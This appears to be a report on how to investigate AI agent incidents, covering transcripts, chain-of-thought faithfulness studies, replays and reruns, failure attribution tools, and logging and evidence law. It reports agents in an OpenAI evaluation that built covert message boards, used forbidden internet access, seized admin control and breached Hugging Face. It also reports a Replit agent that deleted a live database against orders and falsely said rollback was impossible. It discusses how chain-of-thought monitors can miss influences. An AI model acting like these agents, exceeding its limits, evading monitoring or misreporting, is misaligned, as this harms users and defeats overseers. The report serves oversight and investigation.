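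A law could require a company to preserve its transcripts and open them to a public investigator, and the company could still invite researchers in during the first week. The harder problem is giving the investigator the means to read the transcripts, which a legal right to them doesn't provide. OpenAI raised the researchers' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally block analysis of cyberattacks. An outside body would have needed the same amount of computing and a model able to do that analysis.

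### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had records of the agents' behaviour long before July 19. The following entries come from the chronology that OpenAI published:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left the first message for other agents in Artifactory |
| About May 26 | An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board |
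| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents put Artifactory out of action, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations after rebuilding Artifactory |
| July 8 | Agents created a new message board |
| July 11 | Agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 19 | The alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack |

The first message was therefore 68 days old when OpenAI received that alert. On June 27, the company had a log, and responders read it correctly, identifying both the message board and the evaluation behind it. But on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered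 a faster response.

OpenAI has since expanded a system in which AI models monitor agents' chains of thought and actions. It says this system would have detected the relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, but OpenAI developed the current system after studying the attack, so the claim has the same weakness as Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash.

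An alert would also have to lead somebody to act, and that step failed on June 27. OpenAI therefore now expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

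## What records can show about why an AI system acted

A complete and unaltered transcript shows that an AI agent ran a command, but it may not show why. An investigator can ask the agent afterward, read what it wrote while working, or run it again with one thing changed and see whether it still runs the command. These methods may give different answers, and only the rerun tests a cause directly.

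### What the Replit agent said afterward

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the app's live database. SaaStr's account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

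Lemkin questioned the agent and posted screenshots of its answers. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent replied that it had run commands without authorization and panicked when database queries returned no results. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of July 19, in which he said the rollback had worked.

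| Agent's claim | Evidence from outside the agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the live database | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it | True |
| It acted without permission | Lemkin says he had repeatedly forbidden changes | Probably true |
| Nobody could restore the data | Lemkin restored them | False |
| It panicked at the empty queries | None | Unknown |

The last claim, that the model panicked, is the only one that explains the deletion, and nobody could check it. When a model explains an action afterward, it draws on the text of the session and on what it learned in training, which includes many human accounts of mistakes. It might have written that it panicked no matter what caused the deletion. If so, the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

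The reason for the agent's false claim about the rollback is also disputed. SaaStr describes an attempt to conceal the deletion. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit attributed the claim to hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact. An agent without the documentation could easily have made the same mistake with nothing to hide, so the false claim is weak evidence of concealment. Lemkin's report that the agent had earlier invented data and test results is somewhat stronger evidence, because it suggests a pattern. But Replit had an interest in the innocent explanation, and the public evidence for concealment consists mainly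 of Lemkin's posts.

Masad promised a review of what had happened, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. According to AI Investigations, a website for people who investigate AI incidents, no published investigation was known as of June 2026. The site recommends treating an agent's statements about itself as "artifacts, not testimony" and tells responders not to ask an agent for its reasons in the first hours after an incident. One good reason to wait is that every question adds text to the session, which the model's later answers may build on.

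Restoring data that an AI agent deleted can also destroy evidence of why the agent acted. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes what appears to be Replit's documentation, which says that a rollback covers "any database changes and AI conversation context". A user who restores the data may therefore lose the conversation in which the agent deleted it, and saving a copy of that conversation first would preserve the evidence.

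### Whether a chain of thought gives the real reasons

A model writes its chain of thought before it acts, so the text may be part of how it reached the decision. Much of what is known about why agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified tool calls comes from such text. But the text can omit something that influenced the decision, or include a reason that had no effect on it.

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's chain of thought shows why it gave an answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an addition such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

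In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) put 498 questions to 12 openly available models, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged this influence ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a suggestion from the user 53.9% of the time, but a pull toward consistency with an earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. An earlier study that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

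These rates determine how much an investigator can conclude when a chain of thought does not mention a suspected influence. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 5% of the cases in which the hint made no difference (an invented figure). If it mentions the hint in 39.7% of the cases in which the hint did influence it, an omission is about 1.6 times as likely without influence as with it (0.95 / 0.603). If it mentions the hint in 89.9% of those cases, an omission is about 9 times as likely without influence. An investigator would need the rate for the specific model and kind of influence.

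The figures also depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint only while checking an answer it has already reached, and such a mention does not show that the hint influenced the reasoning. The paper also argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

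### When the model has to reason in writing

In August 2025, METR replied to the early hint studies in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, arguing that their hints were too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, so it doesn't need to write about it. But it would probably have to work through a complicated sabotage plan in writing.

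To test this, METR gave models mathematics problems that they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others were puzzles that the model had to solve. A model that got the problem right had almost certainly used the clue. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without a chain of thought. It found only three in which a model might have neither shown its work on the clue nor mentioned it.

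METR also had an AI model read the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, without the clue, and judge whether the solver had used one. The model detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 26. Detection was nearly as good for the easy clues, since a solver that leaves out the clue still has to write something, and an answer without any working is suspicious. But the conditions were favourable, because METR had to prompt the models to use the clues reliably, and it acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

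OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* supports METR's general point. OpenAI found that monitors reading the chain of thought did far better than those that saw only actions and final outputs, and that longer chains were easier to monitor.

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026), Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues identify a limit to METR's argument. They show that a task may require written reasoning even when the influence an investigator cares about does not. For example, a model diagnosing a patient may have to convert laboratory values step by step in writing, but then take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass.

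Researchers tested four models from the Qwen and Gemma families on hard problems, including a medical diagnosis task. They counted a chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without one. Among correct answers that met this condition, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the models' output almost never mentioned these influences.

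The two results are compatible because METR's hard clues required the model to reason about the clue itself, whereas the patient's sex could affect the diagnosis without any reasoning about sex. Bürger and colleagues expect chains of thought to become reliable when a model must reason at enough length about the factor in question. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about a plan with many steps than about a small influence. It could well reveal an agent's plan to break into a server, yet omit that one badly worded sentence led the agent to delete a file.

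### Newer models

Findings about one model may not hold for its successor. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication that used an automated research system from Redwood Research, covered 30 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints relatively often but rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 had mentioned them fairly often. The replication also contradicts Anthropic's statements that its newer models hardly use such hints. All ten Claude models tested still followed them, though less often than older ones had.

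The GPT-5.6 result has a serious weakness because OpenAI, like Google and more recently Anthropic, gives outsiders only a summary of the chain of thought. The summary may have left out a mention of the hint that was in the original text. The choice of judge matters here too, since Claude 3 Opus found considerably less acknowledgment than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same transcripts.

The companies, which can read the full text, also report a decline. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its earlier models. OpenAI also says Astra can complete many more tasks without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though it says the text remains legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar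 concerns about its most powerful models.

If a model needs to write less, its transcript contains less evidence of why it acted, even if the developer keeps every word. Davies and Bearman want developers to let qualified outsiders read the full chains of thought and to publish five standard measures, including how well the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. They found that no leading developer reports all five, but each has appeared in at least one developer's disclosures.

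### What a replay requires

Reruns avoid relying on the model's account of itself. For a replay, an investigator has to restore everything that could have affected the agent's next action:

- The exact version of the model. A later version may behave differently, and the company may have withdrawn the original, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.
- The full input, including instructions from the developer that the user never saw.
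- The sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token, and the random seed, the number from which it generates its random choices.
- The result of every tool call.
- The text of every document the agent retrieved, since a web page may have changed.

Saving the visible conversation may not preserve the input the agent acted on. In a long session, the harness may replace older messages in that input with a summary to save space, a step called context compaction. The summary may omit an instruction that still appears in the visible conversation. AI Investigations says no standard exists for preserving an agent's session, its input at the moment of failure or the tool calls it made.

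When an investigator reruns an agent, recorded tool results are useful only while the agent repeats its recorded actions. If it opens a different folder, the transcript contains no result for that action. The investigator then needs a working copy of the original environment, such as the database as it stood just before the agent deleted it. The copy has to be disposable because the agent may delete the database again.

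### Why the same input can give different output

Even with all of this, a replay may not match the original, partly because of deliberate randomness. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "delete" has a probability of 60% and "keep" has 40%, two runs will often differ. The investigator can remove this variation by reusing the original random seed, or by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero so that the software always picks the most probable token.

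The other reason is rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, does the same after adding the second 0.4, and ends with 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

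The order in which a server adds numbers can depend on other users' requests. The server processes many requests together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the server splits up long sums. The resulting differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks higher. Every later token then builds on a different text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) makes clear that fixing the seed does not prevent this, because the seed controls only the random draws.

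Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reported in September 2025 that it had sent the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. After its engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 outputs were identical (summarized in Zhu, 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*).

That fix slows a server down. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of eleven required reproducible output, the whole server's speed fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second. The paper suggests this may be why companies largely limit the technique to debugging and verification. It proposes checking the output afterward and redoing only the parts that differ, so that most of the extra work is for requests that need reproducible output. *CoRun* (2026) instead arranges requests so that the sums keep the same form. *Reproducibility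 is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproduction is now "a tractable engineering problem" rather than a fundamental limit.

The problem mostly remains for past incidents. If the server ran in its ordinary mode and nobody recorded the batches, an investigator cannot be sure of reproducing the output even with the right model, input and seed.

Exact replay, where possible, is a strong test of a record's integrity. If the model produces the recorded text again, token for token, the harness almost certainly did not invent it. But replay does not explain why the agent acted. If an agent deleted a file, for example, an exact replay only makes it delete the file again. To find out why, the investigator has to change something, run the original and changed versions many times each, and compare the results, which does not require exact reproduction.

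### Changing one thing and running it again

Suppose an agent deletes a customer file after receiving the ambiguous instruction "clean up the project folder". An investigator restores the session to the moment before the deletion and runs it 20 times with the instruction and 20 times without it.

| | File deleted | File kept | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in place | 18 | 2 | 90% |
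| Instruction removed | 3 | 17 | 15% |

The agent deleted the file 75 percentage points more often in the 20 reruns with the instruction than in the 20 without it. If the instruction made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about three times in a million, so the reruns are strong evidence that the instruction makes this agent more likely to delete the file in this situation. The size of the effect is less certain because there were so few runs, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 46 to 87 percentage points.

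It is harder to say whether the instruction caused the original deletion. Bürger and colleagues use a formula from epidemiology for questions of this kind. If *p*₁ is the rate with the factor and *p*₀ the rate without it, then

smallest share of deletions due to the factor = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (0.90 − 0.15) / 0.90 = 83%.

We would expect about 3 of the 18 deletions without the instruction, which leaves 15, or 83%. The true share may be higher, because the instruction may also have contributed to deletions that could have happened anyway. The formula assumes that deletions with other causes are no more common when the instruction is present. With so few runs, chance could also have skewed the 83%, and the real figure could be as low as 52% or as high as 94%.

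An investigator with no other information could estimate a probability of roughly 83% or more that the instruction made the difference in the original run. But the reruns cannot show whether that run was like the 15 or like the 3. For this reason, Bürger and colleagues make claims only about sets of responses, and AI Investigations likewise advises practitioners to report such findings as rates.

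The experiment also doesn't show why the instruction mattered. Removing the sentence removed both the ambiguity and the request to clean up. The investigator could try a third version, "clean up the project folder, but do not delete customer files". If deletions drop to about 3 in 20, the unclear wording was probably the problem. If they stay near 18 in 20, the agent deletes the file even when told not to, and clearer wording would not have prevented the loss.

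The result also doesn't show that the instruction was the only cause. Suppose the file was named "old_copy", and renaming it also cuts deletions to 3 in 20. Both factors would then pass the counterfactual test, as several failures did in the Tempe crash, and their shares would add up to more than 100%. The 3 deletions that happened without the instruction also need another explanation.

The reruns show that the instruction in the input changes what the agent does, but they do not show why. The agent may have treated the instruction as permission, misread which folder it referred to, or followed a pattern from its training. The chains of thought from the 18 deletions may help to distinguish these explanations, and the reruns provide a way to check the chains of thought. If the instruction influenced at least 83% of the deletions but only 5 of the 18 chains of thought (28%) mention it, they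 report its influence at most a third as often as it occurred. An investigator should then be cautious about the other reasons the agent gives.

An agent's explanation after the event can be tested in the same way. The Replit agent said it deleted the database because it panicked at empty query results. With a copy of the session and the database, Replit could have run the agent repeatedly with empty results and with normal ones. If it deleted the database equally often in both cases, the empty results were not the reason. If it did so only when the results were empty, they were probably a cause, though the test would not show whether "panic" was an accurate description of what happened.

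### Finding the step that went wrong

A long transcript may contain hundreds of steps, and rerunning the agent from each one with every plausible change would take a great deal of computation. When several agents work together, the investigator also has to identify which one made the mistake. Researchers are therefore building tools that analyze the transcript of a failed run to identify the agent and step responsible, a task they call failure attribution.

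The first benchmark for identifying which agent and which step caused a failure was Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it contains 184 records of failed runs, 126 from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built system. Human experts labelled each record with the agent at fault and the decisive step, discussing the cases until they agreed. At publication, Zhang and colleagues' best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of the records but the right step in only 14.2%.

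The gap is partly due to there usually being more steps than agents to choose from. In a run with four agents and 50 steps, a random guess names the right agent 25% of the time and the right step 2% of the time. A guess close to the right step may also be good enough in practice, since an investigator can read a few neighbouring steps. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduces another benchmark, therefore also reports how often a method comes within a set number of steps of the right one.

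The simplest methods have a language model read the whole record, judge it step by step, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining record contains the error. Newer methods train a model for the task. AgenTracer, one of the methods described in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, is trained on counterfactual replays. *StepFinder* (2026) starts from real failures and has a language model write new versions of them with different errors. This provides many examples with a known cause, but a tool trained on them may be better at finding errors a language model would invent than errors agents actually make.

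*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that there can be more than one right answer about which step caused a failure. Suppose one agent looks up the wrong price and a second agent, assigned to check it, approves it. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, but Who&When allows only one label. A tool that names the other step gets no credit, though its answer would be just as useful for preventing the next failure. The paper offers a benchmark that accepts several perspectives on each run.

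The labels in Who&When are also expert judgments, not results from rerunning the agents. A high score shows that a tool agrees with people who read the same transcript, and both could miss a cause that the transcript does not contain. The tools are most useful for choosing where to start. An investigator can correct the step a tool identifies, then run the agents from there 20 times to see how often they now succeed.

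## What the law requires to be recorded and how courts treat it

An investigator can rerun an agent only if somebody kept its transcript, and a company may prefer not to keep one. Some laws therefore require companies to keep records. Other rules determine what courts do when one side disputes a machine's record that the other relies on, or when the record no longer exists.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

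The main logging requirements in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, including AI that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness, helps run critical infrastructure or serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognize when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must let the provider that develops the system and the deployer that uses it monitor how it works.

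Article 12 mostly leaves the contents of the entries open. The exception is systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, which must record at least:

- when each use began and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

An investigator could use such a log to check whether a match was wrong. To find out how often the system failed to recognize someone, the investigator would also need the inputs that led to no match, which Article 12 does not require the system to record.

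Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. If an employer uses a recruitment tool that runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor probably controls most of the log. Authorities can request access to the provider's logs. The Act does not require logs to be tamper-evident. Article 15 requires protection against unauthorized outsiders who try to alter the system, but this does not cover a company that edits its own log.

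A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. Article 73 sets the latest dates for the provider's own report, counted from when it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Serious incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
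| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The report is due earlier if the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may send an incomplete report first and must then investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful for replay, which requires the exact version of the model that acted, but it does not explicitly require the provider to keep a copy of that version after telling the authorities about the change.

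These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

Article 12 would not cover many of the systems in this report's earlier cases. The Act leaves cars almost entirely to vehicle regulation, and an agent that writes software is usually not high-risk. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product's release. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents, but the Act does not prescribe a log for this.

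### Standards for AI logs

Standards bodies work out the details that Article 12 leaves open. The draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, which specifies what information a log can contain and how the pieces relate. For a chemical plant, the model might require every entry to identify the sensor that supplied the reading. An investigator could then see that two "valve open" entries came from the same switch.

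The European companion, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard provides the technical specification and the European one relates it to the AI Act, under a 1991 agreement between the international and European standards bodies. A company that follows a European standard written for the Act can be presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard.

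According to Smith, both standards were still drafts in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final draft stage, and prEN 18229-1 had just reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. The presumption will cover only whether a company has met its logging duty, not whether its log entries are true.

### Car recorders in three legal systems

Vehicle rules are much more specific about what a recorder must store, and when:

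| | United States (Part 563) | UN Regulation No. 160, as the EU applies it | China (GB 39732-2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a recorder compulsory? | No, but a car that has one must follow the rules | Yes, in all new cars since July 2024 | Yes, in new models since 2022, unless they have an approved video recorder |
| Main triggers | Speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or an airbag fires | Similar, plus activation of a pedestrian protection system | Similar to the US |
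| Speed before the crash | 5 seconds, twice a second, rising to 20 seconds, ten times a second | 5 seconds, twice a second | 5 seconds, twice a second |
| Vehicle identification number | Not required | EU law forbids storing the last four digits | Required |

All three also require data on braking, the accelerator and the driver's seat belt. The UN regulation also covers driver-assistance systems such as adaptive cruise control, so recorders that meet it can help show whether such a system was on.

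The 8 km/h threshold excludes most crashes with pedestrians. Suppose a car weighing 1,500 kg hits a person weighing 75 kg at 50 km/h and carries them along. The car's speed then falls by

50 × 75 / (1,500 + 75) = 2.4 km/h.

The car would have to be travelling at 168 km/h for hitting a pedestrian to slow it by 8 km/h. The UN regulation's additional trigger helps only if the car has a pedestrian protection system, such as a pop-up hood, and the system activates. An empty recorder is therefore almost no evidence that a car did not hit a pedestrian.

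EU recorder data omit the last four digits of the vehicle identification number. This makes the data less useful for tracking a driver, but it also means an investigator needs other evidence to show where the data came from, such as a record of who removed the recorder from which car. EU law allows authorities to use the data mainly for accident research and analysis. In the United States, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need that person's consent or a court order to access them.

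A crash recorder also may not show whether a person or the car was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, therefore requires a second record. It lists events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over or starting an emergency manoeuvre. The time stamps need only be accurate to within a second. In the Tempe crash, the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and time stamps that coarse could not have shown whether this happened before or after the impact.

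### How the Post Office prosecuted on Horizon's records

Britain's Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, around 2000. Most branches were run by sub-postmasters, self-employed people who were responsible under their contracts for certain losses. At the end of each accounting period they counted their cash, and Horizon compared the count with the amount it expected:

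expected cash = opening cash + recorded receipts − recorded payments

shortfall = expected cash − counted cash.

Horizon calculated shortfalls from all the transactions in a period rather than measuring theft directly, so a single wrong entry could create a shortfall. In 2015, a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash. When the screen did not clear after she confirmed it, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. Its records therefore included £24,000 that had never existed. Fujitsu later found more than 100 similar cases, going back to 2010.

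The Post Office often told sub-postmasters to repay such shortfalls. Some used their savings, while others signed accounts they knew did not balance so they could open the next day. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, charged many of them with theft or false accounting. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and all but 50 to 60 were convicted. Some 236 went to prison.

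Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. In 2010, a jury convicted her of stealing more than £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Fujitsu staff already knew about a bug in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, that had caused discrepancies at about 60 branches, but nobody told her defence. The bug may not have affected her branch, but the jury needed to know that Horizon could show a shortfall when no money was missing.

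### What the 2019 judgment found

More than 500 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, and the High Court ruled on Horizon's reliability on December 16, 2019. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs could cause apparent shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He described the first version of Horizon, which ran until 2010, as "not remotely robust". He had doubts about its successor too, but found the version introduced in 2017 much better.

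The most useful evidence came from outside the branch accounts, in Fujitsu's fault reports and its log of known errors. The two sides' experts used these to identify bugs and the branches they had affected. The Post Office had at first resisted disclosing the error log. The Post Office's expert calculated that bugs could explain only a tiny part of the claimed losses, but the judge rejected that analysis.

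Fujitsu staff could also insert, change or delete branch data remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had publicly denied this for years. Richard Roll, a former member of Fujitsu's support team, testified that staff could insert transactions through a branch's own computer. A Fujitsu manager first disputed parts of Roll's account, then asked colleagues and confirmed that staff could insert transactions this way. A transaction in a branch's records therefore did not prove that somebody at the branch had made it.

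Fujitsu's archive used checksums to detect changes to stored data. The checksums could show that the record of a transaction had not changed since it entered the archive, but not whether the transaction had happened at the branch.

The judgment did not decide what had caused each person's shortfall. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly and disclose its problems. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024 without examining each case. This may have cleared some people who did steal, but in many cases the surviving records were not enough to tell them from the innocent. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports 611 convictions quashed under the 2024 Act and about £1.44 billion paid in redress by the end of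 January 2026. It also reports evidence of problems with Capture, an earlier accounting system, which suggests there may have been more wrongful convictions.

A public inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that Fujitsu employees had known about Horizon's bugs and that Post Office officials should have known, according to City AM. Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* (2025) reports that he could not rule out a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of how the Post Office treated them. A more substantial report was still to come in December 2025.

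The criminal investigation is also slow. By May 2026, police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and held eight million documents, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They aimed to send files to prosecutors by early 2028 but warned that this could take up to five years longer without more staff.

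### The presumption that the computer was right

Sub-postmasters faced a legal obstacle as well as a technical one, because criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) traces this presumption to the repeal of section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act. From 1984, that section required a party relying on a computer's record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended the repeal in 1997, and the presumption has applied since 2000.

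Section 69 had caused difficulties. In a 1997 case, the House of Lords had to decide whether a wrong clock made a breathalyser's results inadmissible, and held that it did not because the clock had no effect on the alcohol reading. The Law Commission thought such disputes wasted time and that it would become harder to prove large networked systems reliable. It also relied on the view that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by people entering wrong data.

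Horizon is a strong counterexample because a false shortfall looked exactly like a real one. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* says the Law Commission reached incorrect conclusions and calls reform urgent. It also mentions a bug at the courts service that caused evidence to disappear or appear lost.

A generally reliable system can still produce many false accusations. Suppose there are 10,000 branches, and 20 sub-postmasters steal money in a year, each causing a shortfall. A bug causes a false shortfall at 1% of the other branches, or about 100. Only 20 of the roughly 120 shortfalls, about 17%, come from theft, even though the bug did not affect 99% of honest branches. A court that presumed the software was correct would in effect treat the 100 false shortfalls as impossible. If staff mistakes also caused some shortfalls, the share caused by theft would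 be even lower.

In principle, a defendant can rebut the presumption. According to the Ministry, once there is evidence that the software may not have worked correctly, the party relying on it must prove that it did. But the best evidence of faults is usually in the supplier's error log, which the defendant has never seen. The defendant may struggle to persuade a court to order disclosure of the log without pointing to a specific fault, which they may be unable to do until they have seen the log.

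Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the rule. Its *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* says that making prosecutors prove that every device works could delay cases. It attributes the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says a new presumption would not stop a party that misleads the court. That last point is correct, but a prosecutor who had to produce the error log at the start could not simply stay silent about it. The Ministry also acknowledges that a change could help defendants question the evidence against them.

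Bringing back section 69 would solve the problem for defendants but revive the disputes over irrelevant faults. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, told the Ministry that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated. Another group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Peter Ladkin, who helped develop Why-Because Analysis, had proposed a two-stage test. A party would first disclose basic information such as known bugs, audits and software changes. It would have to prove the system reliable only if this information was missing or revealed a problem. This would take little work for a well-run system and would have been especially useful in the Horizon cases, where there was an error log to disclose.

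The Ministry also has to decide which records any reform should cover. It proposed including evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports of data extracted from phones. This distinction is hard to defend technically, because a breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor signal, and a location extracted from a phone, as in Casey's murder example, is only an estimate. A better test would be whether the case depends on something the software inferred. The whole accusation in a Horizon case depends on a shortfall the software inferred, whereas the only inferred part of a text message might be its time.

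### How machine records get into American courts

US federal courts have no general presumption like the English one, but they require little to admit a machine's record. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the record needs enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can do this by describing the process that produced the record and showing that the process gives an accurate result. Since 2017, a qualified person's written certificate has often been enough under Rule 902(13). Rule 902(14) similarly allows certificates for copies of data, which an examiner can verify by comparing hashes.

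An authentic record may still be false, as the level readings at Texas City were. The notes to Rule 902(13) therefore allow the other side to object that certified output is unreliable. Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction between authenticity and accuracy because it calls for an "accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examines the consequences of abolishing that rule. It discusses an October 2025 memo to the committee that drafts the evidence rules, which warned that abolition could create problems for simple machine-generated evidence.

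A human expert faces a stricter test under Rule 702, which requires a judge to find it more likely than not that the expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. If the expert uses software, the judge examines that too. But if a technician runs a facial recognition program and simply reports the match, the technician gives no expert opinion, and nobody can cross-examine the program. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes this as the gap that the committee, which Furman chairs, wanted to close.

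### Proposed Rule 707

The committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the proposal.

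Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some thought the rule was premature, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that courts were already seeing such evidence, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on expert testimony cover complex computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). That objection is weakest when no expert testifies, because Rule 702 does not clearly apply then.

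Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to use AI instead of experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead.

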